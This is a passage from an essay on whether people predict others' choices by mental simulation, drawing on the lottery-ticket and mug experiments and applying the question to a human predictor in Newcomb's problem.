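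They took their oddity from a lottery that the psychologist Ellen Langer described in *The Illusion of Control* (1975). She sold $1 tickets with pictures of football players on them to 53 office workers, and the winner would get the whole $53. She let 27 of the workers choose their ticket and handed the other 26 theirs. Shortly before the draw, she asked how much they would sell their tickets for. The choosers asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96, according to *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021). Each ticket had one chance in 53 of winning $53, so it was worth $1 on average. It would have needed about one chance in six to be worth $8.67. Langer concluded that choosing a ticket made people feel more likely to win.

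*Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation* (Nichols, Stich and Leslie, 1995) describes a version of the experiment in which choosers again asked for more. The experimenters then showed observers a videotape of one ticket owner and asked them to predict his price. Some observers saw him choose the ticket, and others saw an otherwise identical tape in which the experimenter handed it to him. Those who saw him choose did not predict a higher price than the others. Nichols and colleagues infer that the observers relied on what they knew about people, which didn't include this effect, and not on their own decision systems.

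The psychologist Anton Kühberger and three colleagues then tried four times to reproduce the difference in prices and failed each time. They also found no published replication of Langer's ticket study in social psychology or decision theory, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015). They suggested that other failures might have gone unreported.

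Nichols and colleagues reply that the ticket owners in their own experiment did show the difference, so simulators should have predicted it, even if it is hard to reproduce elsewhere. This is right only if the difference wasn't due to chance. Even a perfect simulation can't predict that one group will happen to contain more people who ask for high prices. Nichols and colleagues accept that if there is no such effect, their observers' failure to predict it is not evidence against simulation.

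Later evidence makes Langer's explanation doubtful. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and found that choosing rarely made people feel more likely to win. In one experiment, people could bet up to 50 cents on a number from one to six, and bet 21 cents on average whether or not they had chosen the number. The lottery experiments measured bets and confidence, not resale prices, so they don't show that Langer's result was due to chance. But the people who chose their tickets in her study may have asked for more money for other reasons, such as liking the player they picked or dreading selling a ticket that went on to win.

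In *Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets?*, Bar-Hillel and Neter (1996) found evidence that regret affects choices. They gave 61 students lottery tickets and offered each an expensive chocolate truffle for swapping tickets with someone else. Of the 36 who refused, only five thought their own ticket was more likely to win. When the experimenters gave students pens instead of tickets, more than 90% agreed to swap. Whether students expected to find out that a ticket they had given up had won made no consistent difference. The students who refused seem to have disliked the thought of swapping and then losing.

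### Predictable and unpredictable oddities

Heal accepted, for the sake of argument, that Langer's effect was real, and used her own restriction to explain why the observers missed it. She thought a chooser's higher price came from something other than reasoning, so nobody should expect to simulate it.

Stich and Nichols object that people predict some equally odd reactions very well. In a story by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a car to the airport and arrive half an hour late for their flights. Crane's plane left on time, but Tees's was delayed and left five minutes ago. When asked, 96% of people said Tees would be more upset. Both men have missed their planes and neither could have done anything about it, so it is hard to see why Tees's reaction is more rational than a ticket owner's. Heal uses "rational" broadly enough to include shortcuts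 and habits of thought, but she gives no way to tell in advance which reactions qualify. Stich and Nichols suspect that she counts a reaction as rational whenever people can predict it, in which case her restriction would explain nothing.

They suggest keeping the restriction but dropping rationality from it. Some of our mental mechanisms may respond to pretended beliefs and wishes, while others respond only to real ones, and only research can show which are which. The revised theory can explain any failure of prediction after it happens. But Stich and Nichols admit that the theory-theory can too, since its defenders can always say that people's information about minds was wrong.

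They therefore recommend studying people whose own decision-making is impaired. If we predict others with the same system we use to decide, these people should also be bad at predicting others. Researchers have found a similar pattern for disgust. People with Huntington's disease, which damages the brain, have difficulty both feeling disgust and recognising it in faces. But they can still recognise disgust from other things they see, which suggests that they also have information about it to draw on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most researchers now think that we use both simulation and generalisations, though they don't know how much each contributes.

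### The price of a mug

When people mispredict their own future choices, differences between people can't explain the mistake. George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler showed a university class a mug with the school's logo and asked about half of the students to imagine owning it. For each of 40 sums between 25 cents and $10, these students said whether they would keep the mug or trade it for the money. Everyone then received a mug and made the same choices for real. In one group, whose results Nichols and colleagues give, the students had predicted that they would want an average of $3.73 to give up the mug, but they wanted $5.40 once they had it. Those who hadn't made a prediction wanted $6.46.

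People want more money for something once they own it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. Someone without a mug is therefore likely to guess too low when predicting an owner's selling price, even if they are predicting what they themselves would ask after getting one.

A defender of simulation theory can say that the students' decision systems worked properly but had the wrong inputs, because the students pretended to own a mug without feeling the attachment that comes with having one. Nichols and colleagues find this implausible. The students had just examined the mug, and if pretence fails in so simple a case, they argue, it is a mystery why our predictions are usually right. But everyday predictions rarely have to be so exact. A forecast that is $1.67 too low is often still good enough to predict that an owner will refuse 50 cents and accept $10.

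Missing inputs might also explain the lottery results. Kühberger and his colleagues argued that nobody knew which details of the situation raised the choosers' prices, so the observers might not have had the right ones. Nichols and colleagues answer that the tape included every detail anyone had suggested. But a tape doesn't show what someone is thinking. In the few cases where Klusowski and colleagues found that choosers felt more likely to win, it was because some people already believed one option was luckier and chose it. An observer who doesn't know about such a belief can't include it in a simulation.

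Heal agrees with this reply that a predictor's mistaken beliefs can spoil a simulation, but she doubts that they explain these failures. She says that owning a mug doesn't make it better as a mug, so the owner's stronger wish to keep it isn't rational and a simulation will miss it. On either explanation, the predictor can reason perfectly from the inputs and still get the price wrong, because the inputs leave out the owner's attachment to the mug.

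A full simulation of the owner wouldn't have this problem. It would believe it owned the mug rather than pretend to, and would presumably be as attached to it as the owner is.

### Imagining someone else's choice of boxes

Suppose a human predictor fills your opaque box after asking herself what she would do in your place. If she makes no allowance for differences between people, she will make the same prediction for everyone. Suppose also that she is a one-boxer, and that the choosers are 89 one-boxers and 37 two-boxers, like the readers who wrote to Scientific American. She will be right about 71% of them. But she will be right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so the average of her accuracy rates for the two groups is one half, which is below Lewis's threshold. Your choice is then no evidence about what is in the box, so evidential decision theory, like causal decision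 theory, recommends taking both boxes.

To do better, she has to adjust for how you differ from her. People find this difficult and often assume that others know what they know. If you think the predictor is a fraud, she can pretend to think so too. But one-boxers and two-boxers may agree on every fact about the problem, want the money equally, and differ only in how they get from beliefs and wishes to a choice. A two-boxer who feeds a one-boxer's beliefs and wishes into her own decision system will wrongly predict two-boxing. She could instead work through the argument for one-boxing as if she accepted it, or remember that followers of evidential decision theory usually take one box. If she does the latter, she is applying a generalisation, which is how people predict others according to the theory-theory.

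If the predictor reasons as you do, her forecast may depend on a decision procedure that you share, and functional decision theory then recommends one-boxing. A causal decision theorist wants to know whether they could be the chooser she is imagining. Gordon describes this kind of imagining as a change in who "I" refers to, like an actor becoming a character, so while the predictor imagines being you, "I" refers to you in her imagination. But the predictor is the only person thinking, and she still knows who she is and can stop imagining to do something else.

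Functionalism supports this answer. As Stich and Nichols point out, a pretended state with all the causes and effects of the real one would be the real one. The predictor's pretended wish for the million doesn't make her reach for a box, so a functionalist has good reason to deny that it is a real wish, and even better reason to deny that it belongs to a second person who might be you. A causal theorist facing this predictor can therefore be confident of being real, and should take both boxes.

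Cooper and colleagues mention this literature in a footnote, but say they are unsure how it bears on their thesis that being predicted should make you unsure which being you are. The literature seems to count against a literal reading of the thesis. People predict each other constantly, and a friend who correctly guesses what you will order for dinner gives you no reason to suspect you exist only in the friend's imagination.
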